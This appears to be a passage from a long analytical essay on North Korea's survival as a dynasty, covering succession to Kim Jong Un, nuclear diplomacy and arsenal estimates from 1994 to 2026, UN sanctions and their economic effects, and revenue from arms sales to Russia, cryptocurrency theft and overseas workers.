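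On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on Kim Jong Nam's face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon after. The women, one Indonesian and one Vietnamese, said they thought they were taking part in a television prank. Malaysian police named several North Koreans as suspects, four of whom had left the country on the day of the attack. North Korea denies responsibility, but the evidence against it is strong because few states can make VX and no other government had an obvious motive.

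### Whether North Korea refutes Caplan

Kim Jong Un had plenty of the foreign exposure that is supposed to demoralise an heir. As a boy he attended an English-language school in Switzerland and then an ordinary German-language public school, and he loved American basketball. He still went on to run North Korea's prison camps, and did so for longer than he had been at school. Kim Jong Nam also went to school in Switzerland, and by his own account he lost his father's trust by urging reform when he returned. Exposure may well soften some heirs, but a ruler with several sons can pass over the ones it has affected.

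The other half of Caplan's dilemma is that a closed regime falls dangerously behind. North Korea fell far behind South Korea, but this was less dangerous than Caplan assumes, because China protected it and its threat to Seoul deterred an attack. A great power without a protector, such as the Soviet Union, might be much less likely to survive falling behind.

Caplan's theory of hereditary rule has done worse. Neither heir gave up power or became a figurehead. Two cases cannot settle the matter, but they fit better with KevinDC's idea that a dynasty can select for brutality. There may also be a simpler explanation that does not depend on the heirs' characters. Khrushchev could blame Stalin for the terror and present himself as the remedy, but Kim Jong Un's claim to rule rests on his descent from Kim Il Sung, so he can hardly denounce what his father and grandfather did without weakening that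 claim.

Purges may also affect successors in the opposite way from the one KevinDC described, because a dictator who eliminates ruthless rivals probably eliminates reformers as well. According to the Hoover Institution's comment, Kim Jong Il had removed anyone capable of independent thought, which left no Gorbachev or Deng Xiaoping to take over.

North Korea's successions are also less unusual than talk of a "succession problem" suggests. Goldring and Ward count 153 regular successions in dictatorships between 1946 and 2012, nearly as many as the 179 coups in the same period. Since the end of the Cold War, China has had three and Vietnam four. The death or retirement of a dictator is an opportunity for change, but many regimes survive it.

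### The next heir

After reading Fifield's biography, Caplan raised his estimate of the probability that Kim Jong Un would rule for life from 85% to 90%. He wrote that Kim's death would again leave the outcome to chance.

The most visible candidate to succeed Kim Jong Un is his daughter. South Korean officials call her Kim Ju Ae and believe she was born around 2013. State media first showed her in November 2022, beside her father at the launch of a long-range missile, and she travelled with him to Beijing in September 2025. South Korea's National Intelligence Service called her the most likely successor in January 2024 and told lawmakers in February 2026 that she was close to being formally designated. The party congress later that month re-elected her father as general secretary but announced no post for her.

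The agency relies heavily on her public appearances and on how state media treat her, and these signs can be misleading. In February 2016 South Korean officials said that Kim Jong Un had executed Ri Yong Gil, then the army's chief of staff. Ri reappeared three months later with new party posts. The country has also never had a woman as supreme leader, and it is unclear whether generals and party elders would accept one.

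38 North's *Succession at the Crossroads* (2025) advises governments to think less about who would win a struggle among the leading candidates and more about how it might unfold. It warns particularly of provocations against South Korea, which would fit the suspicion that Kim Jong Un used the 2010 attacks to establish himself.

How the succession goes depends largely on when Kim Jong Un dies. If he lives to 69, as his father did, it will come in about 2053, when Kim Ju Ae will be around 40 and will have had decades to prepare. If he dies in the next few years, she will inherit as a teenager. Her mother, her aunt Kim Yo Jong or a group of generals would then have to govern in her name, and the Kims have never had to rule through a regent.

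## Threats and bargains over nuclear weapons

Foreign governments have had little influence over who rules North Korea. They have tried much harder to stop it from building nuclear weapons, by threatening to attack or by offering energy, money and recognition. Most of these efforts aimed only at containment, since a successful strike or deal would have left the Kims in power. Their failure has still made the regime harder to check, because removing it by force would be far more dangerous now than in 1994.

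### The plan to bomb Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites. The main site was Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, where a small reactor turned some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium, once separated from the used fuel, are enough for a bomb. By the early 1990s American intelligence agencies suspected that the North had secretly separated enough for one or two bombs. The administration of George H. W. Bush considered using force, but even Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, rejected it, according to the National Security Archive (2017), a Washington group that publishes declassified records.

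In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor in a way that hid its past operation from inspectors. The used fuel contained enough plutonium for another five or six bombs. William Perry, by then Bill Clinton's defence secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), Perry is confident that the attack would not have spread radiation. He decided against it because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South and start a much larger war. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002) reports that he had also prepared to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for that war.

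The Pentagon expected a war with North Korea to kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months, according to an Associated Press story on iNFOnews. Those figures leave out civilians and North Koreans. South Korea's defence minister told Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a cable in an earlier National Security Archive collection (2014).

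The strike would probably only have delayed North Korea's weapons programme. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, recalled that nobody thought it would end the programme. As he explains in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025), the aim was to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiating table.

A full war might have removed the regime. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, advised that one or two North Korean bombs might "add to the carnage, but not change the eventual result", which he expected to be the North's defeat. If he was right, and if China had stayed out this time, the United States and South Korea could have ended the regime by war in 1994, but neither was willing to accept the losses it would have involved.

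On 16 June Clinton's advisers were briefing him on the war plan when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. According to the foreign-policy analyst Ted Galen Carpenter, Clinton had told Carter only that he "had no objection" to the trip. Kim Il Sung had offered to freeze work at Yongbyon in exchange for new talks. Carter announced the offer live on CNN, which made it very hard for Clinton to refuse.

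### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the resulting deal, the Agreed Framework, on 21 October 1994.

| North Korea's obligations | American obligations |
|---|---|
| Freeze the reactor, the plant for separating plutonium and two larger reactors under construction, and eventually dismantle them | Arrange two light-water reactors, a type that is harder to use for making bombs, by a target date of 2003 |
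| Store the used fuel under inspection and later let it leave the country | Supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready |
| Stay in the NPT, and account for past plutonium before key parts of the new reactors arrived | Give assurances against nuclear attack and move towards normal relations |

South Korea was to pay for most of the reactors, and the State Department expected its share to be about $3 billion.

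The freeze on plutonium held for eight years. One of the unfinished reactors could soon have supplied plutonium for about six bombs a year, according to the Heritage Foundation's 1994 paper *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*. At that rate it would have supplied enough for about 40 bombs between 1996 and 2002, but North Korea never finished it.

Both sides fell short of their promises. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, shipments arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. An IAEA official told American auditors in 1997 that North Korea had not fully accepted inspections. Worse, the North had secretly begun to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about this in October 2002 and said afterward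 that the officials had admitted it. North Korea later denied having made the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and by the end of the year North Korea had expelled the inspectors and was preparing to restart its reactor.

Critics of the Agreed Framework point out that the cheating began while Clinton was still in office and trying to improve relations. Its defenders reply that in 2002 the plutonium was still in storage under inspection, while the uranium programme was probably years from producing a bomb. Both points are right, and together they suggest that ending the oil shipments was a mistake. Washington could have maintained the plutonium freeze while it bargained over uranium. The oil had cost it roughly $50 million a year, though continuing the shipments would have meant supplying a government that it knew was cheating.

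### Withdrawal from the treaty and the six-party talks

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT at once. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had already given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, so it claimed that only one day remained. No other state has withdrawn. The UN Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April and took no action.

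Perry and Ashton Carter (no relation to the former president) had planned the 1994 strike together. They now warned that North Korea could extract plutonium for about five bombs within weeks, and could then move it anywhere. Until then, an attacker could aim at a few large buildings. But the risk to South Korea was much the same as in 1994, and the United States was about to invade Iraq. It did not strike North Korea, which went on to separate the plutonium.

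China then hosted talks with both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes in return for energy, recognition and a statement from the United States that it had no intention of attacking. The parties left the order of these steps vague, and the next day North Korea said it wanted a light-water reactor first. The National Security Archive noted that Washington and Seoul also appeared to disagree about whether the North was entitled to civilian nuclear power.

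The US Treasury had meanwhile accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the authorities there had frozen about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks because of the freeze, and it tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The United States could have helped release the money earlier to keep the talks going, as it did in 2007. It is hard to know whether this would have prevented the test, because North Korea already had the plutonium and had probably spent years preparing.

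The talks had one more success when North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor in 2007 and blew up its cooling tower in 2008, and the United States removed the North from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The two countries then failed to agree on how inspectors would check what the North had declared. North Korea left the talks in April 2009 after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch. It also expelled the inspectors again, and none have worked in the country since.

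### Six nuclear tests

Foreign scientists estimate the power of North Korea's tests from the seismic waves, and their results vary widely. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Date | Approximate yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 2–5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 6–16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 7–16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 10–25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 100–250 |

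North Korea described the last nuclear device it tested as a hydrogen bomb, and the yield makes that plausible. In November 2017 it tested a missile with a likely range of more than 13,000 kilometres, enough to reach any city on the US mainland. It has not shown publicly that a warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere at that range.

President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury" that year, and his government considered military action. Perry compared the likely casualties of a nuclear war in Korea to those of the First or even the Second World War. He did not expect an unprovoked nuclear attack, because North Korea's leaders wanted to survive. He feared that an American strike would provoke a conventional attack on the South, that the war would grow, and that the leaders would use nuclear weapons once they saw they were about to fall. If he is right, the risk of nuclear use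 is greatest when a war is close to removing the regime.

| Year | Estimated weapons | Expected cost of a war |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | None to two | About 540,000 American and South Korean military casualties in three months, plus civilians and North Koreans |
| 2003 | One or two, with plutonium for about five more | Similar, with more risk of nuclear use |
| 2017 | 10–20 | Casualties on the scale of a world war if it became nuclear |
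| 2026 | About 60 | At least as high as in 2017 |

The 1994 figure comes from military planners, the 2017 figure is a former official's rough comparison, and the estimates for 2003 and 2026 are inferred from the size of the arsenal. The exact numbers matter less than the change in who was at risk. In 1994 nearly all the civilians in danger were Korean, but by 2017 Americans and Japanese also had to consider losing cities.

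### The summits of 2018 and 2019

Kim Jong Un met Trump in Singapore in June 2018. They signed a short statement in which Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and Trump promised security guarantees. The statement included no timetable or inspections. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

Trump and Kim's second meeting, in Hanoi in February 2019, came closer to a real exchange. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the economic sanctions in five of the 11 UN resolutions against North Korea. Croucher (2026) writes in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man* that these sanctions hurt the most. Trump said this amounted to lifting all the sanctions, pointed to nuclear sites elsewhere, and walked out. The two met again at the Korean border in June, and talks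 between officials collapsed in October.

Accepting Kim's offer would have closed North Korea's only known source of plutonium, but it would also have removed most of the outside economic pressure and left the existing bombs and at least one other uranium plant in place. That was a poor deal if the goal was complete disarmament, but it looks better now that the estimated arsenal has grown. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated 20 to 30 warheads in early 2019 and now estimates about 60. Some of the growth could have come from material made outside Yongbyon, so the deal might have prevented only part of it.

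Each of these bargains included some promise not to attack North Korea. Such a promise is probably unavoidable, since no government will give up its weapons while the other side still plans to overthrow it. Even a successful deal would therefore have made an external check less likely, at least while both sides kept to it.

### The 2022 law and the new constitution

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on when the country would use nuclear weapons. Its five conditions for using them include a nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership or the nuclear command. The North may fire first if it judges that such an attack is imminent. The law gives Kim sole control of the arsenal but requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

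Since 2016, South Korea has had a public plan to target the North's leaders in a war. If killing Kim could prevent a nuclear launch, his enemies would have a strong reason to try it first. An automatic nuclear response to such an attack would remove that reason, provided they believed it would happen.

The threat may be a bluff, because carrying it out would require some officers to be able to launch without Kim's order, and a ruler who relies on coup-proofing is unlikely to trust many of his generals with nuclear weapons. But nobody planning an attack could safely assume that it was. The clause on imminent attacks is also dangerous, since a nervous government with poor intelligence could mistake a military exercise for the start of a war.

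North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution in 2023 and revised the constitution again in March 2026. The new text formally calls the country a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and sets rules for commanding its weapons, according to *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the text also expands Kim's authority over those weapons and drops the goal of reunifying Korea. The government published the full text only in November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026).

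Han thinks these changes effectively end the chance of a traditional disarmament deal. They certainly make it more embarrassing for Kim to agree to one, but not impossible, because he can rewrite the constitution, including this part, whenever he likes.

### The arsenal in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. The accompanying press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), uses the more cautious "possibly". Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) notes that SIPRI's estimate has doubled since 2023. Han estimates that the North has 60 to 100 weapons and can make material for another 7 to 18 each year. Even at the low end, the arsenal would roughly double by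 2035.

Without inspectors, these estimates depend mainly on satellite images and on assumptions about how much material each plant produces. American intelligence analysts estimated in a leaked 2017 assessment that North Korea already had up to 60 weapons, several times SIPRI's figure for that year. Analysts are more certain that production is growing. In September 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 linked groups of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

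On 25 November Kim Jong Un toured a nuclear materials plant, a factory for nuclear-powered equipment and the nuclear weapons institute, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026). Sputnik's *Kim Jong-un Unveils New Nuclear Materials Plant* (2026) reports that the materials plant was new and that Kim ordered a major acceleration of the nuclear build-up. RT's *Kim Jong-un inspecciona la producción nuclear de la RPDC (FOTOS)* (2026) reports that he also warned that North Korea would treat any attempt to take away its nuclear status as a declaration of war. These Chinese and Russian state outlets had few sources besides North Korean state media.

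Satellite images provide better evidence that the building is real. In *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, Zwirko (2026) uses them to show work on a large new facility beside the main reactor. He thinks the facility is probably connected to Kim's call for more nuclear material, but its purpose is not yet certain.

Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un’s latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, suggests that Kim may also have been showing Washington what kind of arms control talks he would accept. Croucher proposes a smaller bargain than any earlier one. North Korea would stop making nuclear material, let inspectors into Yongbyon and the suspected enrichment site at Kangson, and formally give up nuclear tests, in exchange for limited and reversible sanctions relief. It would keep its existing warheads. Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador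 to Washington, objects that such a deal would convince Kim that he had been right to build them, and that he would spend the money gained from sanctions relief on his forces. Those are serious drawbacks, but with China now silent about denuclearisation, nobody has a convincing plan for getting North Korea to give up its warheads.

### Whether the bomb explains the regime's survival

North Korea's regime lasted more than 40 years without nuclear weapons, so fear of attacking a nuclear power cannot be the only reason it has survived. It may have secretly had one or two bombs by the early 1990s, but it did not test one until it was 58 years old. Before it had the bomb, other deterrents must have protected it, mainly its allies and its ability to devastate Seoul with conventional weapons. Even in 1994, Perry's reasons for not striking were about a conventional war.

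The nuclear programme also put the regime in danger. It was the main reason the United States considered attacking in 1994 and 2017, and the reason for the UN sanctions. North Korea might have faced fewer threats if it had never tried to build a bomb.

People who think the bomb was essential can point to Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003, and to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been foolish to disarm. The Libyan case suggests that one use of the bomb is to stop outsiders from helping a revolt. North Korea has not had a revolt large enough to test this.

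The bomb therefore explains little of the regime's survival before 2006 and probably somewhat more of its survival since. The size of its effect is hard to judge because the older deterrents are still in place. The bomb may matter most as a backup in case those deterrents are lost, for example if China stopped protecting the North or South Korea found a way to destroy the guns near the border quickly.

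### Venezuela and Iran

North Korea can also be compared with other hostile governments that the United States has recently attacked. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York for trial. The United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it joined Israel in a wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

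| | Venezuela | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None | None, but an advanced enrichment programme | About 60 |
| Means of retaliation | Very limited | Missiles and allied militias | Nuclear missiles, and artillery within range of Seoul |
| Allies with a treaty duty to defend it | None | None | China and Russia |

The pattern fits the view that nuclear weapons keep a regime safe, but North Korea differs from the other two countries in every row of the table, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bomb. Iran is the more informative case because its enemies attacked even though it could hurt them with conventional weapons. However, Israel had already badly weakened Iran's defences and allies.

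Removing a leader also did not necessarily remove the regime. Maduro's vice-president took over in Caracas, and Khamenei's son succeeded him in Tehran. An attack that killed Kim might likewise leave his party and security services in charge and give them a reason to use their nuclear weapons.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, attributes the different treatment of Iran and North Korea to what their governments want. In September 2026 he warned that a nuclear Iran would be like having a "North Korea in the Middle East", according to The Jerusalem Post's *'North Korea in the Middle East'*. The journalist Jooheon Kim (2026) reports in *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* that Rubio contrasted the two countries in November, saying that Kim Jong Un wants to stay in power and is not trying to expand.

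Perry also thought that North Korea's leaders cared mostly about survival. But in 1994, when they had at most a bomb or two, American officials considered going to war to stop them from getting more. Washington is more tolerant now, probably partly because it lacks good alternatives. Han, however, thinks that the arsenal has outgrown its defensive purpose, and notes that North Korean forces practise nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases.

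After the 2025 bombing, the American senator Angus King worried that Iran's leaders would look at Kim and decide, "We need an insurance policy." They would struggle to copy him. A government is most exposed while it is still building its first bombs, and North Korea got through those years with Seoul already within range of its guns.

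## Sanctions and the help of China and Russia

Sanctions have been outside governments' main way to punish North Korea without starting a war. The UN Security Council banned its weapons trade in 2006 and most of its ordinary trade by the end of 2017. The aim was to stop the nuclear and missile programmes, so even complete success would only have contained the country.

In 2014 the UN commission of inquiry urged the Security Council to sanction the officials most responsible for crimes against humanity. It opposed economy-wide sanctions because the population was already poor. The Council did roughly the opposite, though its sanctions could still have led indirectly to a check on the ruler, either by leaving him unable to pay his elite or by persuading China to abandon him.

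### What the sanctions ban

| Resolution | Date | What prompted it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all arms exports; a panel of experts to investigate violations |
| 2087 and 2094 | January and March 2013 | Satellite launch and third nuclear test | Wider powers to seize goods; limits on banking |
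| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Inspection of all cargo; limits on mineral exports |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Yearly cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver, zinc and statues |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Long-range missile tests | Complete bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; first cap on refined oil; no new permits for workers abroad |
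| 2397 | December 2017 | Longest-range missile test so far | Lower cap on refined oil; ban on importing machinery and metals; all workers abroad to go home within two years |

Until 2016, UN Security Council sanctions mostly targeted weapons, luxury goods, and specific officials and companies. The Council then began sanctioning whole industries. Its 2016 and 2017 bans covered about 90% of what North Korea had been exporting, including coal, which had earned more than $1 billion a year from sales to China.

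The oil limits mainly restrict refined products. North Korea may import 500,000 barrels of these a year, a small fraction of what it used before. But the cap on crude oil, 4 million barrels a year, is about what analysts believed China was already sending through a pipeline under the border river. The law firm Steptoe, in a 2017 note to clients, listed a complete oil ban and the return of all overseas workers among the few remaining options. It warned that either could lead to a dangerous escalation because the regime "would be unable to sustain itself". That December, the Council ordered the workers home but did not ban oil completely. The regime survived, but many of the workers never left their host countries.

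No central body enforces these rules, so each government has to apply them through its own customs officers, banks and courts. A committee of all 15 Security Council members keeps the list of banned people and companies and grants exemptions. According to the United Nations, the committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States adds its own sanctions, which can shut a foreign bank out of the dollar system for handling North Korean money.

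New UN sanctions need nine Security Council votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In May 2022, after a series of North Korean missile launches, 13 members supported an American draft that would have further restricted oil, banned tobacco sales and blacklisted the Lazarus hacking group. China and Russia vetoed it and called sanctions inhumane, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime*. BusinessWorld called this the Council's first public split over punishing North Korea since 2006.

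The veto also keeps old sanctions in place, because they have no end date and the United States can veto any resolution to lift them. North Korea has tested missiles for years without new UN penalties because of the veto, but China and Russia cannot legally cancel the penalties they voted for in 2017.

### What the sanctions did to the economy

South Korea's trade promotion agency compiles North Korea's trade figures from the customs records of the North's trading partners, which leave out smuggling and arms sales. The growth rates below are estimates by the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. Several of them appear in The Kathmandu Post's *North Korea posts fastest growth in 8 years in 2024* (2025).

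| Year | Exports ($ billion) | Imports ($ billion) | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9% |
| 2017 | 1.8 | 3.8 | −3.5% |
| 2018 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −4.1% |
| 2019 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −4.5% |
| 2021 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1% |
| 2022 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2% |
| 2023 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 3.1% |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.7% |

North Korea's official exports fell by more than 90% between 2016 and 2018, while its imports fell by only about 30%. It was importing over $2 billion more than it officially exported, so it must have had other sources of money, such as savings, smuggling, wages from workers abroad and theft.

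The effect of sanctions is very hard to measure after January 2020, when the government closed its borders to keep out COVID-19. For the years before, the Bank of Korea's estimates imply that the economy shrank by about 7% between 2016 and 2019. A 2023 study by the economist Jihee Kim and three colleagues found a larger effect. They used satellite images of night-time lights, taken before the closure, to compare places whose industries depended on banned goods with places whose industries did not, and found that the first group had grown dimmer. Using an economic model to turn that difference into a national figure, they estimated that the sanctions cut manufacturing output by about 13% and real income by about 15%.

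The sanctions hurt by either measure, but the border closure cut imports by about three-quarters in a single year, far more than the sanctions had. Kim Jong Un imposed the closure himself, kept trade very low for two years, and faced no known large-scale unrest. It therefore seems unlikely that somewhat tighter sanctions would have brought him down.

The economy has since largely recovered, growing by 3.5% in 2025, its third year in a row above 3%, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). The economist Randall Jones writes in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* that output has passed its 2017 level. Multiplying the Bank of Korea's yearly growth rates together suggests that output is still about 2% below 2016, the last year before the broadest bans, and that the country has lost most of a decade of growth. Jones warns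 that the estimates deserve some scepticism. North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s, and the Bank of Korea has to value northern output at southern prices.

Ordinary people may not have gained much from the recovery. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the price of rice rose more than fivefold and the North Korean won lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar. North Korea's income per person is about one twenty-eighth of South Korea's.

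### Why economic pain did not change the policy

The sanctions were based on the idea that economic losses would persuade the government to give up nuclear weapons. But the people who lost most, such as garment workers and fishing crews hurt by bans on textile and seafood exports, had no influence over that decision. The government had stayed in power while several hundred thousand people starved, so it was unlikely to disarm to protect these workers.

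The economist Yong Suk Lee found signs that the burden was shifted this way in night-time lights from 1992 to 2013. When sanctions tightened, the gap in brightness between cities and the countryside widened, and Pyongyang and areas near the Chinese border did relatively well. The data end before the broad trade bans, but the state had the same reasons afterwards to protect the capital and let remote areas go dark.

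Sanctions also delayed humanitarian aid. Charities needed the committee's permission to import even simple metal medical tools, and banks were reluctant to handle their money. A 2019 report for Korea Peace Now, a campaign against the sanctions, estimated that delays and funding shortages in UN aid programmes had contributed to nearly 4,000 deaths in 2018. The campaign had an interest in a high number, and the report did not separate the effect of sanctions from donors' unwillingness to give.

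The elite suffered much less. Luxury goods have been banned since 2006, but Kim has continued to ride in foreign limousines. President Vladimir Putin gave him two Russian ones in 2024, although Russia had voted for the ban. Keeping a few thousand important people loyal takes a small share of the economy, so Kim can keep paying for it even in bad years.

China also filled much of the gap. Its firms kept supplying food and consumer goods, which the resolutions mostly allow, and some bought banned goods from North Korea. One government told the UN's experts that North Korea had shipped 3.7 million tons of coal in the first eight months of 2019, two years after its coal exports were completely banned. Most of the coal went to China.

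### Whether stricter sanctions would have worked

Supporters of sanctions can reasonably reply that the programme would have grown faster without them. North Korea has had to smuggle foreign electronics and metals in small batches at high prices, and sanctions have reduced the income it could spend on missiles. The best evidence that they hurt is Kim's offer in Hanoi in 2019 to close Yongbyon in return for relief from the 2016 and 2017 measures. Supporters can also point out that his arsenal has grown quickly since 2023, as enforcement weakened, though the government may have just finished plants that it started years earlier.

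The other reply is that nobody fully enforced the sanctions. China enforced them strictly in late 2017 and early 2018, but relaxed once Kim began meeting foreign leaders. The strictest period lasted about a year, which is hardly long enough for a state with savings to run out of money.

Both replies are plausible, and the second is probably right about the facts, but it does not offer much of a plan. Full enforcement needs China's cooperation, and China was willing to press Kim only as long as the pressure did not endanger the regime. It would therefore not apply sanctions strict enough to force Kim to choose between his weapons and his survival.

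### Russia ends the expert panel

From 2009 a panel of experts investigated violations for the Security Council's sanctions committee. Its eight members traced ships, questioned companies and published what they found. Unlike the sanctions, the panel's mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it. On 28 March 2024 thirteen Council members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April.

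The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the debate over Russia's veto of the panel's renewal. Russia's representative called the panel a tool of the West that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs, and said the sanctions had failed and had burdened the population. The American representative replied that the panel had begun reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's representative compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

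Russia had a point about the sanctions' results, but closing the panel did nothing for the population. The American explanation also fits the timing better. As the think tank Crisis Group points out, Russia voted to renew the panel in March 2022 and March 2023, so the war in Ukraine had not by itself changed its position. By March 2024, Russia was buying North Korean shells and missiles, purchases that resolution 1874 forbids.

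Russia had also asked, with China's support, for the sanctions themselves to require renewal every year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. This would have let Russia end all of them with one veto, as it had ended the panel. The United States refused.

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue monitoring the sanctions. Russia and China cannot block its reports, but it has no UN authority, and its members are all either the United States or its allies. North Korea dismisses it as a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

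The MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, nearly seven years after the deadline for sending them home. They earned the government $450–800 million in 2025, more than its official exports earned in 2024. The state takes 80–90% of their wages. Most are in China, but 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, some on student visas and some building military drones. The ranges are wide because the member governments can learn little without access to either country.

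Coal exports have recovered too. A Seoul-based human rights group and a British research company traced shipments through China and Russia, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The UN sanctions committee amended an entry on its blacklist as recently as 13 November 2026, but it no longer has its own investigators.

### Arms and troops for Russia

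In its first report, in May 2025, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, and at least 100 ballistic missiles by the end of that year. From October 2024, North Korea also sent about 15,000 soldiers, by South Korean estimates, mainly to help drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in September 2025 that about 2,000 of them had died.

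In return, according to the MSMT, Russia supplied air defence equipment, systems for jamming enemy electronics, and more than a million barrels of refined oil between March and October 2024, over twice the annual UN limit. It also shared data on how the missiles performed in combat, which helped North Korea make them more accurate. Jones says Russia sent food and tourists as well.

Much of the recovery came from the arms trade. Heavy and chemical industry grew by 10.7% in 2024, the fastest rate since the Bank of Korea's estimates began, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. Outsiders don't know how much Russia has paid in total, or how much of that was in cash.

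For most of the period since 1953, North Korea did little harm abroad compared with the harm it did at home. Its weapons and soldiers have now killed people in Russia's war against Ukraine, so containment has weakened along with the sanctions. The income from Russia may not last. Russia will need fewer shells when the war ends, and may then have less reason to protect North Korea.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and remote workers

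North Korea's hackers can raise money without any trading partner's consent. On 21 February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest known cryptocurrency theft, worth about four times North Korea's official exports in 2024. The FBI blamed North Korea within days.

Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that released funds only when several managers approved. The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software, and then altered the page where Bybit's managers approved transfers. The managers approved what looked like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the wallet.

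Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and at least $6.75 billion in total. The government receives less because the brokers who launder the coins take a share and exchanges sometimes freeze part of the money. Attribution is also uncertain for smaller thefts, since criminals can imitate one another's methods.

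North Korea also earns money from programmers who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs with foreign companies. Many of them live in China or Russia. Helpers in the United States receive the companies' laptops and keep them running at home, so that the workers appear to be in the country. An Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, ran one of these "laptop farms" and helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies, which paid them about $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The UN panel estimated in its last report that such workers earned $250–600 million a year. MSMT says the best of them earn up to $10,000 a month.

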